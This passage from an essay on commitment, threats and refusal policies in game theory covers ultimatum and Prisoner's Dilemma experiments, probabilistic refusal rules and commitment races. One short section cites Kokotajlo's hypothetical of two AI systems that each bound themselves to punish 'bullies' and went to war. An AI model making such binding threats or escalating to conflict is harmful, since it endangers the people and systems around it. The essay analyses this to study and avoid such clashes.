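| None (8/2 was the only split) | 14 | 22 |

Replacing 10/0 with 5/5 as the alternative raised rejections by 42 percentage points when proposers chose and by 22 when they had no control. So about half of the effect seems to come from what the proposer did, and the rest from the responder comparing what she got with what she might have got. This split is rough because the groups were small. The fall from 60 to 37 percent, for example, is compatible with a true difference of about 3 to 43 points.

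Yudkowsky thinks people in these experiments behave suggestively like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them. Suppose the proposer wants only money and predicts the responder perfectly. A responder who will refuse 8/2 but accept the alternative gets 5 instead of 2 in the 5/5 game and 8 instead of 2 in the 2/8 game, but nothing instead of 2 in the other two games. The most profitable policy is therefore to refuse 8/2 in the first two rows of the table and accept it in the last two. Similarly, the students rejected 8/2 more often in the first two rows than in the last two.

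But fewer students refused in the 2/8 game than in the 5/5 game, even though refusing gains twice as much there. They seem to have excused proposers who could be generous only by taking the small share themselves. This is better explained by responders refusing in order to protect a fair split, which the 2/8 game doesn't offer, than by responders refusing whenever it would pay.

What players consider fair also depends on how they got their roles. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and proposers then tended to offer about a third of the money instead of half. As with Wertheimer's moral baseline, whether an offer looks like an imposition depends partly on what each side is entitled to.

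### Did refusing help the people who refused?

Refusing 8/2 could not have helped the Sydney students, because a computer made the offers, using the same rates as the proposers in Falk and colleagues' study. The students believed the offers came from other participants. In the 5/5 game, the computer offered 8/2 to 31 percent of responders, regardless of which offers they would refuse. A student who accepted everything could expect 4.07 units, while one who refused 8/2 could expect 3.45.

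Real proposers wouldn't have changed this, because the game was anonymous and they couldn't have known any one student's policy. Each student was like a driver facing a committer that knows only the averages. As a group, though, the students rejected 8/2 often enough to make offering it unprofitable. If everyone accepts 5/5, a proposer gains by offering 8/2 only if fewer than 37.5 percent of responders reject it. Sixty percent of the students rejected it, so a proposer who offered 8/2 would average 3.2 instead of 5.

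These results don't settle whether the refusals were rational. Schwarz could say that the students valued their pride at more than 2 units, so refusing had the best consequences by their own values. A logical decision theorist could say that the students were following a policy that is good when proposers anticipate refusals. Both accounts predict a high rejection rate when the proposer could have made a fair offer and a low one when no better offer was available.

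Another explanation is that people mistakenly apply habits from ordinary life, where others remember who gives in, to a game with a stranger. Güney and Newell reasoned that, if so, a real chance to build a reputation should produce even more rejections. They had 96 people play four rounds without anonymity. On average, 52 percent rejected 8/2 in the 5/5 game, 38 percent in the 2/8 game and 23 percent in the 10/0 game. These rates were fairly close to those in the anonymous game.

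The exception was the game in which the proposer had no other option, where the average rejection rate rose from 14 to 49 percent. A reputation for refusing can't get a better offer from a proposer who has none to make. Responders may have gradually realized this, since the rate was 74 percent in the first round and 17 percent in the last, though it also fluctuated in between.

### Leaving the decision to a delegate or a die

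A committer that wants its demand to look like a hazard can put another person or a chance device between itself and the target. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested how well this works with groups of four students in Zurich. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. A could also make B choose between the two splits. Afterwards a receiver could spend one point to take up to seven points away from the others. In another version, A could leave the decision to a computerized die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 percent of the time.

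The unfair split cost the receivers the same however it came about, but they punished it differently.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it, though A could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it, though A could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A used the die and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |

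The die is a more useful comparison for the puzzle than Blount's random offers, because A chose to let chance decide, whereas nobody was behind Blount's offers. Receivers still took points from A when the die produced the unfair split, but about a third fewer than when A chose that split directly. Bartling and Fischbacher's own measure of responsibility doesn't account for this reduction, because it divides responsibility among the people whose moves made the unfair outcome more likely, and A was the only such person. Receivers also responded to the result of the roll, taking only 0.56 points from A when the die came up fair, even though A had made the same choice.

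(A neutral person isn't treated as chance either. Bartling and Fischbacher mention an experiment by Charness in which workers responded more generously to a randomly set wage than to one set by a neutral third party.)

A's who delegated to B could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Only 17 percent of A's delegated when receivers couldn't punish, but 56 percent did when they could. Over ten rounds with changing partners, receivers kept punishing mainly B, and the share of A's who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second.

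The receivers may have had good reason to blame B, who could have chosen the fair split. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) removed that possibility by giving the intermediary a choice between two unfair outcomes. Player A still escaped some of the punishment by delegating, and the intermediary was punished more than when A chose directly. Receivers shifted some of the blame to whoever moved last, even though A had made an unfair result certain, which suggests that people don't reliably trace a harm to its origin. In Chicken, the target is the only driver with a move left after the committer has thrown out its wheel, so people may shift some of the blame to the target.

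The tactic can also backfire. In an experiment by Garofalo and co-authors, a spokesperson sometimes announced a decision that somebody else had made. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished unfair decisions more heavily if a spokesperson announced them, and they punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker. Spokespersons were more likely than decision makers to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to dodge blame.

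All these receivers were punishing a division they could no longer change, not deciding whether to give way. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a closer case, an ultimatum game by Fershtman and Gneezy in which the proposer could hire a delegate and pay him to make unfair offers. Responders accepted more unfair offers from delegates, and proposers earned more by using delegates. But a rejection also cost the delegate his payment, so responders may have been sparing him. If so, they accepted because of what a rejection would do, and the offer's origin mattered little.

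### A fixed rule with a person or a program behind it

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can follow a fixed rule that makes full cooperation the other player's best reply and still takes most of the gains. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One such rule defects in the first round and whenever the other player defected in the previous round. If the other player cooperated, the rule cooperates 69 percent of the time after its own cooperation and 54 percent of the time after its own defection. Someone who always cooperates with this rule gets about 1.9 a round, while the rule gets 3.7. If they always defect, both sides get about 1. Like the program in Mechanical Blackmail, the rule reacts to what the target does, but the target cannot change it.

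In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against computer programs, some extortionate and others generous. Both kinds gave the students similar incentives to cooperate. The students cooperated 67.7 percent of the time with the generous programs and 34.2 percent with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. Students who held back cooperation also lost money, but against the strongly extortionate program, each cent they gave up reduced its earnings by about 2.6 cents.

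The experimenters didn't tell the students whether they were playing a person or a program. Six students sat in the room at a time, behind partitions and under pseudonyms, so many may have assumed their opponent was one of the others. The result therefore can't show how people treat a rule when they know no person is applying it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, told half of their 256 students that the opponent was a fixed computer program and the other half only that it was a "fixed opponent". Some students played 60 rounds and others 500. Over 500 rounds, students who knew they faced a program cooperated with the extortionate one 68 percent of the time, about as often as with the generous one. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26. Among students who played 500 rounds but had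 not been told this, cooperation with the extortionate program declined over time, and the generous one earned more.

People cooperated more with the same rule, at the same payoffs, when they knew it was a program. But over 60 rounds, extortion did no better than generosity, even against students who knew. They may have needed more time to find the best reply to a rule that partly randomizes. These students seem to have treated the program more as part of the environment, to be learned and lived with, than as someone to be taught a lesson.

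That was sensible in the laboratory, because the program would have followed the same rule even if every student had been known to refuse. Outside the laboratory, somebody might install such a program because people give way to programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that firms could use these rules to raise their profits. They leave open whether people would treat a human who follows a fixed rule as they treat a computer. That question is closer to the one about the committer.

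In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that people with more power than their partners soon began to exploit them, and gained by it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the experimenters paid a bonus to whichever of two people finished ahead. Partners could try to discipline an extortioner by defecting, at a cost to both, but the extortioners held out and their partners gave way.

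The bonus gives the extortioner a reason to hold firm that doesn't depend on predicting that this particular partner will yield, just as a collector's payment gives a driver a separate reason to part with his steering wheel. To test deliberate commitment, an experimenter could let proposers study a responder and then decide whether to give up the power to make a fair offer. A comparison group of proposers would lose that power at random. Both groups of responders would then face the same 8/2 split from a proposer who could offer nothing else, and any difference in their rejections would have to come from the reason the fair offer was unavailable.

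## What a refusal policy should refuse

A target that wants to deter committers must decide which commitments to refuse, and how reliably. In Chicken, it has four possible policies. It can always swerve for a car that can't turn. It can refuse conditional threats but swerve for unconditional commitments. It can refuse every responsive commitment, conditional or unconditional. Or it can swerve with a probability just low enough that the other driver has no incentive to throw out the steering wheel.

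The table shows what a committer will do if it knows the policy. The last column gives the target's average payoff if a committer throws out its wheel anyway, for instance because it misjudged the target.

| Target's policy | What a committer that knows it does | Target's payoff against that committer | Target's payoff if the wheel is gone anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Throws out the wheel | −1 | −1 |
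| Refuse only conditional threats | Throws out the wheel | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse every responsive commitment | Keeps the wheel | 2 | −100 |
| Swerve just under 97.1 percent of the time | Keeps the wheel | 2 | −3.83 |

### Refusing only conditional threats

A target that refuses only conditional threats will drive straight even if the committer has bound itself to the rule "if you drive straight, so will I". A committer that knows this will instead throw out its steering wheel, which commits it to driving straight unconditionally. In Chicken, it still gets 5 this way, and the target swerves and gets −1, the same as if it always swerved. The policy also adds the risk of a crash, because a committer that misjudges the target may make the conditional threat, and both will then drive straight.

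The policy works better when the committer can profit only by making the harm depend on whether the target pays. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a baron who blackmails a countess over their affair. If he reveals it, each loses 100, and if she pays, she gives him 10. She would have no reason to pay if he were going to keep quiet whatever she did, or reveal the affair whatever she did. He profits only from the rule "pay or I reveal it", so a countess known to refuse conditional threats keeps her money.

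Even the baron may find a way around this. Suppose he gives the countess's letters to a scandal magazine eager to print them, in return for a share of whatever she pays to buy them back. By Schelling's definition, the magazine's offer is only a warning, because the magazine would profit from printing the letters anyway. If the countess pays to prevent that, the baron gets his money without threatening anyone. He would not have handed over the letters if he had expected her to refuse, so his move is responsive in the same way as the missing wheel.

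### Refusing every responsive commitment

A policy of full refusal has to cover people who change themselves or their circumstances to get around it. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* suggested that the countess should refuse to pay anyone who would leave a committed refuser alone, but should pay those who would blackmail even a committed refuser, unless they had made themselves that way to exploit the exception.

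Whether this is worth doing depends on how many commitments it prevents. Let *d* be the target's loss from giving way and *L* its loss from the crash, both measured against a race with no commitment. Let *c*₁ be the chance of facing a commitment if the target's policy is to pay, and *c*₀ the chance if its policy is to refuse. A target that pays loses *dc*₁ on average, and one that refuses loses *Lc*₀. Refusing is better when *Lc*₀ is less than *dc*₁, or

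*c*₀/*c*₁ < *d*/*L*.

If anyone who commits against refusers would also commit against payers, the left-hand side is the share of commitments against a payer that would also have been made against a refuser. In Chicken, where *d* is 3 and *L* is 102, the limit is about 2.9 percent, as found earlier.

The rule also shows why someone who refuses threats should still pay his rent or mortgage. A bank will repossess his house for nonpayment even if it knows that he never gives in to pressure, so *c*₀ and *c*₁ are nearly equal.

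As with Schwarz's $1 blackmailer, small demands are the hardest to refuse. Suppose the committer rigs its car to go straight unless the target accepts a weighted coin that lets the committer win 60 percent of the time. That coin would lower the target's average payoff from 2 to 1.4, so *d* is only 0.6, while *L* is still 102. Full refusal is then worthwhile only if fewer than 0.6 percent of such commitments would have been made anyway. A committer that understands this can make small demands one at a time, and the target will find it hard to justify risking a crash over any one of them.

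### Giving way slightly too rarely

The target can deter a committer without refusing every time. Throwing out the wheel benefits the committer only if the target swerves more than 102/105 of the time, about 97.1 percent, because one crash in 35 races cancels the committer's gains from the other 34. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) therefore recommends swerving slightly less often than that.

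If the wheel is gone anyway, a target with this policy gets −1 about 34 times in 35 and −100 the other time. The average is −3.83, which is 5.83 worse than the coin toss. The policy does better than always swerving if 5.83*c*₀ is less than 3*c*₁, that is, if fewer than about 51 percent of commitments would have been made anyway. Full refusal does better than always swerving only if that share is below 2.9 percent.

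The same calculation works for other games. Let *F* be the committer's payoff from a fair split, *G* its payoff if the target gives way, and *K* its payoff if the target refuses. Committing doesn't pay if the target gives way with a probability below

(*F* − *K*)/(*G* − *K*).

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* uses an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each earn $6 every three rounds if both always cooperate, or $3 if both always defect. The first player insists on defecting every third round while the second always cooperates, which would give the first $7 and the second $4. The formula limits the second player's probability of accepting to 3/4. If the second player accepts with a probability of 74 percent and otherwise always defects, the first averages $5.96, slightly less than the $6 it would have earned by cooperating.

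The next table applies both policies to cases from earlier sections. The second and fourth columns show the largest share of commitments that could be made anyway before always giving way becomes the better policy.

| Case | Limit for full refusal | Highest chance of giving way that still deters | Limit for giving way just less often than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.9% | 97.1% | 51% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
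| Farmers facing bandits who must travel | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| A firm whose rival moves first | 87.5% | 67% | 95% |

In Chicken and Mechanical Blackmail, the committer gains what the target gives up, and a refusal hurts both equally. The last column is then 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*), which stays above one half however small the demand. So the probabilistic policy also works for the weighted coin, where full refusal was hard to justify.

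The policy helps the farmers much less. The bandits gain 20 sacks when the farmers pay and lose only 10 when they refuse, so the farmers would have to refuse two demands out of three to remove the bandits' expected gain, and they would die when they refused. The policy lets a target give way often only if a refusal would hurt the committer badly. Chicken is therefore a favourable example for showing that the policy is mild.

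The target also has to carry out the refusals. If it rolls a die and gets "drive straight", it faces the same certain crash as a full refuser, and Schwarz would object just as strongly. A target that privately rolls again until the die lets it swerve always swerves, and a committer that predicts this will throw out its wheel. A commenter on Samin's post asked how a person could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives. One reply was to be unpredictable without using a die, as states are in nuclear deterrence. Another suggestion was to publish a record of one's past responses to similar situations.

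The figure of 97.1 percent rests on three assumptions: the committer predicts the target's policy accurately, the target knows the committer's payoffs, and both accept the coin toss as fair. Accurate prediction is demanding, because the committer has to distinguish a driver who swerves 97 percent of the time from one who always does. The target can make this easier by swerving less often. At 90 percent, the committer would average −5.5 without its wheel. But when the committer would have removed its wheel whatever the target's policy, the target's loss rises from 5.83 to 12.9. The policy then does better than always swerving only if fewer than 23 percent of commitments would have been made regardless of it.

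A committer may predict the target's policy accurately and still not act on the prediction. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a refusal policy has no effect on committers that deliberately ignore it. These committers would add to *c*₀, and a target that met many of them would do better to swerve.

### Unfair offers in the ultimatum game

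Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the division of $10. His responder accepts any offer of at least $5, which it considers fair, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

With an exponent of 1, the proposer would average exactly $5 from any unfair offer. The extra 0.01 makes each unfair offer slightly worse for the proposer than a fair one. The responder accepts $4 about 83 percent of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. For an offer of $3, Arbital gives an acceptance rate of 71 percent and an average of $4.97 for the proposer.

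A responder who rejected everything below $5 would also deter unfair offers. But if the proposer sincerely thought $4.99 was fair, both would get nothing over one cent. A commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder accepts $4 only 40 percent of the time. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's rule is better because it lets the responder accept as often as possible without inviting unfair offers.

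By the same formula, a proposer can meet the robot's demand for $9 at most 55 percent of the time without giving anyone a reason to build such robots. A proposer who meets it that often averages only 55 cents.

Real responders don't follow this curve very closely. In the figures that Yudkowsky quotes, people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone checks an intuitive answer, accepted $4 about 92 percent of the time. Proposers therefore earned more by making them a slightly unfair offer, averaging $5.52 when they offered $4 and $4.95 when they offered $5. But these responders accepted $3 only 51 percent of the time, rejecting it much more often than the formula requires.

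Yudkowsky suggests that the harshness may make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, and doves accept it with 90 percent probability, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, and the proposer can't tell which, offering $3 earns more on average than offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse $3 more often to remove that advantage.

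The same is true in Chicken. If half of all drivers always swerve and the committer can't tell who they are, the other drivers must swerve less than about 94 percent of the time to keep the average swerving rate below 97.1 percent. If nine in ten always swerve, the rest must swerve less than about 71 percent of the time. Every driver benefits when committers keep their steering wheels, but only the drivers who sometimes refuse to swerve risk crashing.

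### Whether the target can ignore the committer's origin

A full refuser has to find out why the committer bound itself. According to Samin, a target that uses the probabilistic policy can respond to the committer's behavior alone. The formula includes the committer's payoffs but not its history, so a committer gains nothing by hiding its motives or making itself as simple as a stone.

A real rockfall shows that the target does have to know something about a hazard's origins. Rocks have no payoffs, so the formula gives no probability for them. Suppose a driver uses the probability from Chicken instead and swerves for 34 rockfalls out of 35. If being hit is as bad as a crash and swerving has a payoff of −1, she averages −3.83, whereas always swerving would give her −1. She gains nothing by sometimes refusing to swerve, because the same number of rocks will fall next year. Samin later agreed,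 in the exchange about boulders, that drivers should swerve for natural ones.

Partial refusal requires much less knowledge than full refusal. If a driver can't tell rocks from disguised committers, full refusal is worthwhile only if always swerving would bring her more than 33 committers for every real rock. Swerving just under 97.1 percent of the time also deters the committers but loses her only 5.83 for each rock, so it is worthwhile if always swerving would bring more than about 0.94 committers per rock. She therefore has to judge only whether committers would outnumber rocks. On most mountain roads they obviously wouldn't, so she should always swerve.

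If disguised committers are common, a driver can still look for evidence that would be hard to fake. A committer gains at most 3 by removing the wheel, so a disguise that lowers his payoff by more than 3 isn't worthwhile. She can safely swerve for a landslide that blocks the whole valley, because nobody would stage one to win a game of Chicken. She should be more careful about a single boulder that one person could have pushed. As the prize grows, more elaborate disguises become worthwhile, and evidence that was good enough on the road may be useless in a dispute over a company or a border.

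### When the target doesn't know the payoffs

Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. Taken literally, this advice would have people drive into boulders, though Samin explained that the stones in the post stood for players with known payoffs. Most people who face a demand know only a little about the other side's payoffs.

A small error about how often to swerve can leave the target worse off than if it always swerved. Suppose a collector secretly pays the committer 1 for its steering wheel. The committer will now throw the wheel out if the target swerves more than 96.2 percent of the time. A target that still swerves 97 percent of the time, believing this is low enough to deter the committer, will face a car without a wheel in every race. It will crash in 3 percent of races and average about −4, compared with −1 if it always swerved.

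The best reply is to choose a probability of swerving that would deter the committer even if its payoffs favoured committing as much as the target thinks plausible. If the collector might pay as much as 20, the target should swerve less than 78 percent of the time. When the wheel is gone for some other reason, the target then loses almost 25 compared with the coin toss, so the policy does better than always swerving only if fewer than about 12 percent of commitments would have been made anyway. If the collector might pay 50, that limit is under 6 percent. As uncertainty about the payoffs grows, the probabilistic policy becomes more like full refusal and requires the same confidence that committers rarely make mistakes.

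A target can narrow the range by working out what the committer stands to win and lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that extortion works well only if the extortionist can gain a lot compared with what he might lose. The target therefore needs to know what the committer would lose by carrying out the harm, as well as how much it would hurt the target. For the bandits at the farm, the injuries they would risk and the ammunition they would use matter more to this calculation than anything they say about their determination.

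Economists have found a similar mixture of acceptance and refusal without assuming logical decision theory. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees which policies are possible and puts one forward, and a responder who must approve or reject it, often without being able to judge it. She approves proposals she can't judge some of the time. If she always approved them, he would too often choose ones that helped him at her expense. If she always rejected them, he would have no reason to choose ones that hurt her, and she would do better to approve.

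In one example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from and the responder can judge his choice one time in four. When she can't, she approves it only about 17 percent of the time. About 84 percent of his proposals would benefit both of them, but only 34 percent of his proposals pass. Both can gain if she can judge proposals more often, mainly because more of them then pass. This supports trying to learn the payoffs before letting a die roll decide whether to approve.

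But the responder who can't judge a proposal expects to do equally well by approving or rejecting it, while a driver facing a car without a steering wheel knows that she will die if she doesn't swerve. The model explains why someone might refuse at random when she doesn't know what she is being offered, but it doesn't show that anyone should carry out a refusal that she knows will be fatal.

Sometimes the target can't see how much the committer has taken. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a party that claims territory or another resource while a second party decides whether to accept the claim or fight over it. The less clearly the second party sees the claim, the greater the risk of conflict. A committer that knows it will keep its claim modest may therefore gain by letting the target inspect it.

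### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

In their calculations, Samin treats the coin toss as fair and Yudkowsky treats $5 as fair. Neither derives this from a deeper principle, and according to Arbital, nobody may ever be able to. Two parties can also sincerely disagree about what is fair, and each will then see the other as the one making demands.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, offers a way to reach a deal when two players disagree about what is fair. A player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other player also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. Suppose two players will get 8 each if they fail to agree. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If the first player accepted this, others would have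 a reason to adopt the second player's idea of fairness. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second player. Both then do better than they would without a deal, but the second player gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing by insisting on its idea of fairness.

The later idea of accepting at random does slightly better here. If the first player accepts the 11 and 13 split just under 80 percent of the time, it averages about 10.4 and the second player averages just under 12, but the deal fails one time in five.

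A commenter on the 2013 post proposed giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In this example, the first would be certain to get 11 and the second 12. Another commenter pointed out that the second player gets 12 however little it says the first deserves, so a spiteful player could name a lower figure without losing anything. A small penalty for unfair claims removes this temptation, and players who trust each other more can use a smaller penalty. *Cooperative Oracles* turns the idea into a formal model by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

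Some players may not want to take part in such a procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an aggressive player who is confident that its opponent will back down. If both agree to settle for a compromise when their demands conflict, the opponent no longer has to fear a disastrous fight and may ask for more. The aggressive player therefore declines. The opponent could promise to ask for no more than it would have without the procedure, but it is hard to prove what it would have asked for in a situation that never happened.

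Repeated offers cause a different problem. Suppose a proposer offers $1 out of $10, the responder accepts half the time, and after a refusal the proposer comes back with $5. As Samin notes, the proposer averages $7. A refusal now leads to a fair deal worth $5 to the proposer instead of leaving them with nothing, so *K* in the formula equals *F*, and the highest safe chance of accepting the first offer falls to zero. Samin therefore recommends rejecting every opening offer from someone who may return with a better one, and using the die only for the final offer.

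Refusing to reopen talks works against a seller who holds back their best offer on purpose. But a seller may also return with a lower price because another buyer has dropped out, or because both sides have learned more about what the goods are worth. A commenter on Samin's post argued that a buyer who refuses to reopen talks will lose good trades, while one who always reopens them can be exploited. Nobody in the discussion found a rule that avoids both problems. A buyer who can check the reason for the new price can avoid them, because a rival bidder's withdrawal is often easier to confirm than a seller's sincerity.

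It is also unclear whether people should change their idea of fairness after many refusals. If they do, a stubborn opponent can shift it by refusing often enough. Samin would let children who are learning what is fair adjust to one another, but not adults to strangers with very different minds. But if one person sincerely thinks $4 is a fair share, the other thinks it should be $5, and neither ever adjusts, about one deal in six will fail for as long as they keep meeting.

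## Whether refusal is itself a commitment of the same kind

A driver who resolves never to swerve for a car without a steering wheel has also fixed her behaviour in advance, and she does so because she expects committers to leave her alone. If she knew that they would throw out their wheels anyway, she would swerve, since swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −100. A participant in an online discussion of threats asked whether "I will ignore all threats" is itself a threat, because the speaker promises to act against their own interests to make other people treat them better. If it is a threat, it isn't obvious why the committer should be the one to back down.

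### Putting refusal to the same tests

| | The committer throws out its wheel | The target adopts a policy of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What it expects | The target will swerve | The committer will keep its wheel |
| What it would do if it expected the other side to hold firm | Keep the wheel | Swerve |
| The other side's payoff if the move works | −1 instead of 2 | 2 instead of 5 |
| Each side's payoff if the move fails | −100 | −100 |

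By the test for origin, refusal is as responsive as the missing steering wheel. The repaired definition of a threat also requires that a commitment leave the other side worse off than if whoever made it had expected that side to hold firm. If the target had expected the committer to hold firm, the target would have swerved and the committer would have got 5. Because the target refuses, the committer gets 2. Each side's commitment takes 3 from the other, so both are threats by this definition.

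Under definitions based on form, the refuser is more likely than the committer to count as making a threat. By Schelling's definition, throwing out your steering wheel is only an ordinary commitment. But "If you throw out your wheel, I will drive straight at you" is a threat, because the speaker declares a reaction he would certainly rather not carry out. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that accepting unfair offers only some of the time is also a threat by the textbook definition, since a responder who turns down $4 out of $10 leaves both herself and the proposer with less.

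In Chicken, we can distinguish throwing out the wheel from refusal by comparing each with a baseline in which neither driver has bound itself and both can expect the coin toss. Throwing out the wheel lowers the target's payoff from 2 to −1. Refusal changes nothing until somebody throws out a wheel. We can make this comparison without first deciding which driver is making a threat, but we do have to know what drivers who haven't bound themselves would do. So far we have only assumed that they would toss a coin.

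That assumption matters more in bargaining over $10. A responder who rejects anything below $5 follows the same sort of rule as the robot that rejects anything below $9, with a lower threshold. We need a reason to treat $5 as the baseline before we can call the robot's rule extortion and the responder's rule resistance.

One possible reason is that two people can both follow the $5 rule and still share $10, whereas two people who each insist on $9 get nothing. Similarly, two refusers toss a coin, while two committers crash. Anyone can check this without deciding who is threatening whom. The check doesn't single out $5, since two people who each insist on only $3 can also reach a deal, but it does count against the robot.

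The check is less useful when the two people are in different positions. Suppose they are dividing $10, but the second can't keep more than $6. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives them $5 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, here $10 and $6, so the first gets $6.25 and the second gets $3.75. If the first person refuses anything below $6.25 and the second refuses anything below $5, there is no deal, and both can sincerely say they were resisting an unfair demand.

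In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that differ over these same two standards. Each has bound itself to punish bullies severely. When they meet years later, each counts the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war, though neither set out to extort anything. We can therefore use a baseline to tell refusal from extortion when the parties agree on what would happen without any commitments, or are in such similar positions that an equal split is the obvious choice. In other cases, we need a view about fairness before we can apply a baseline.

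### Who adapts to whom

Even if refusal is more justified than extortion, it protects the target only if committers adapt to it. DiGiovanni questions why the target should expect them to. The target doesn't choose its policy by looking at the committer's, because a target that did so could be exploited. A committer can reason the same way. If it expects many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, it may make one without finding out how this particular target would respond. When a commenter suggested that agents would see a commitment to refuse high demands and lower their own, DiGiovanni answered that the agent making the high demand could reverse this reasoning.

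James Faville of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, makes the same objection in a comment on Samin's post. Faville distinguishes strategies that depend on the other side's strategy from those that don't. The second kind includes refusing all threats regardless of why someone made them, accepting threats with a fixed probability, and making threats regardless of the target's refusal policy. Faville argues that both sides have the same incentive to use such a strategy, which is to make the other side adapt.

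The table of policies shows this. The committer can predict the target's response and keep its wheel if it expects a refusal, or it can throw out the wheel whatever it expects. The committer's payoff is listed first.

| | Target yields to a missing wheel | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Committer predicts and adapts | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Committer ignores the target's policy | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

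In two of these combinations, neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. In one, the target refuses and the committer adapts. In the other, the committer ignores the target's policy and the target yields. The target prefers the first and the committer the second, so choosing policies is another game of Chicken.

The two sides are not in exactly the same position, however. If the target's policy is already settled, the committer never gains by ignoring it. The committer gets 5 from a yielding target either way, and it avoids a crash with a refusing one only if it adapts. Ignoring the target's policy is worthwhile only if doing so persuades the target to yield. A target that has settled its policy, and can show this, therefore has an advantage. The committer's best chance is to settle its own policy before it learns the target's.

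Faville's distinction also shows a weakness in refusing only responsive commitments. His example of a strategy that depends on the other side is to refuse more often when the threatener has accurately predicted one's response. This spares the target some crashes with committers that would have bound themselves anyway. But it also gives committers a reason to stop predicting, because the target refuses them less often if they know nothing about it. A target that refuses regardless of the committer's reasons removes that incentive, but crashes with every committer that bound itself without predicting the target's response.

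DiGiovanni also considers whether refusing unfair demands could settle the matter if nearly everyone adopted the same policy. Agents might do this if they all reasoned alike, but two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a problem differently or notice different evidence. It also isn't clear that experience would bring their methods closer together, because the best way to bargain depends on the other party, and agents that have faced different opponents may learn different lessons. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand and an extreme one is riskier.

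### Racing to commit first

If the side that settles its policy first has the advantage, both sides will want to hurry. Suppose two drivers are each 98 percent sure that the other will yield. Each calculates that throwing out the wheel is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100, or 2.9, compared with 2 for the coin toss. Throwing out the wheel has the higher expected value for any driver who is more than about 97.1 percent sure, so both do it at the same moment and get −100 each.

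Neither driver has necessarily misjudged drivers in general. If 98 percent of drivers yield, each has judged the population correctly and happened to meet one of the other 2 percent. The danger is quite small when drivers know the figures. Let *f* be the share of drivers who throw out their wheels, and suppose the others swerve for them. In random meetings, a driver without a wheel averages 5 − 105*f* and a driver who keeps it averages 2 − 3*f*. Throwing out the wheel stops being worthwhile once more than 1 driver in 34 does it, and at that share only about one race in 1,156 ends in a crash.

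The result is much worse if many drivers overestimate how many others will yield. If half of all drivers throw out their steering wheels because they wrongly believe that 98 percent of the others will yield, a quarter of races end in a crash, and the drivers without wheels average a payoff of −47.5.

Agents could avoid a clash of commitments by learning more before they bind themselves, but Kokotajlo explains why they might not. He considers agents that look only to future consequences and so give way to any commitment they have learned about. They would do better as a group if they all waited to learn more, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little. One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the clash and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early leaves them less time to become wise.

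People may escape many of these races because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and asks how badly this might have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. Kokotajlo also once resolved to always follow the policy that looked best in advance, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

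The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a related mistake in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). He considers games in which both players choose at once, and the rule of picking the strategy that would do best if the opponent saw it and gave the best reply. Under this rule, driving straight in our version of Chicken would be worth 5 and swerving −1, so two drivers who follow it both drive straight and crash.

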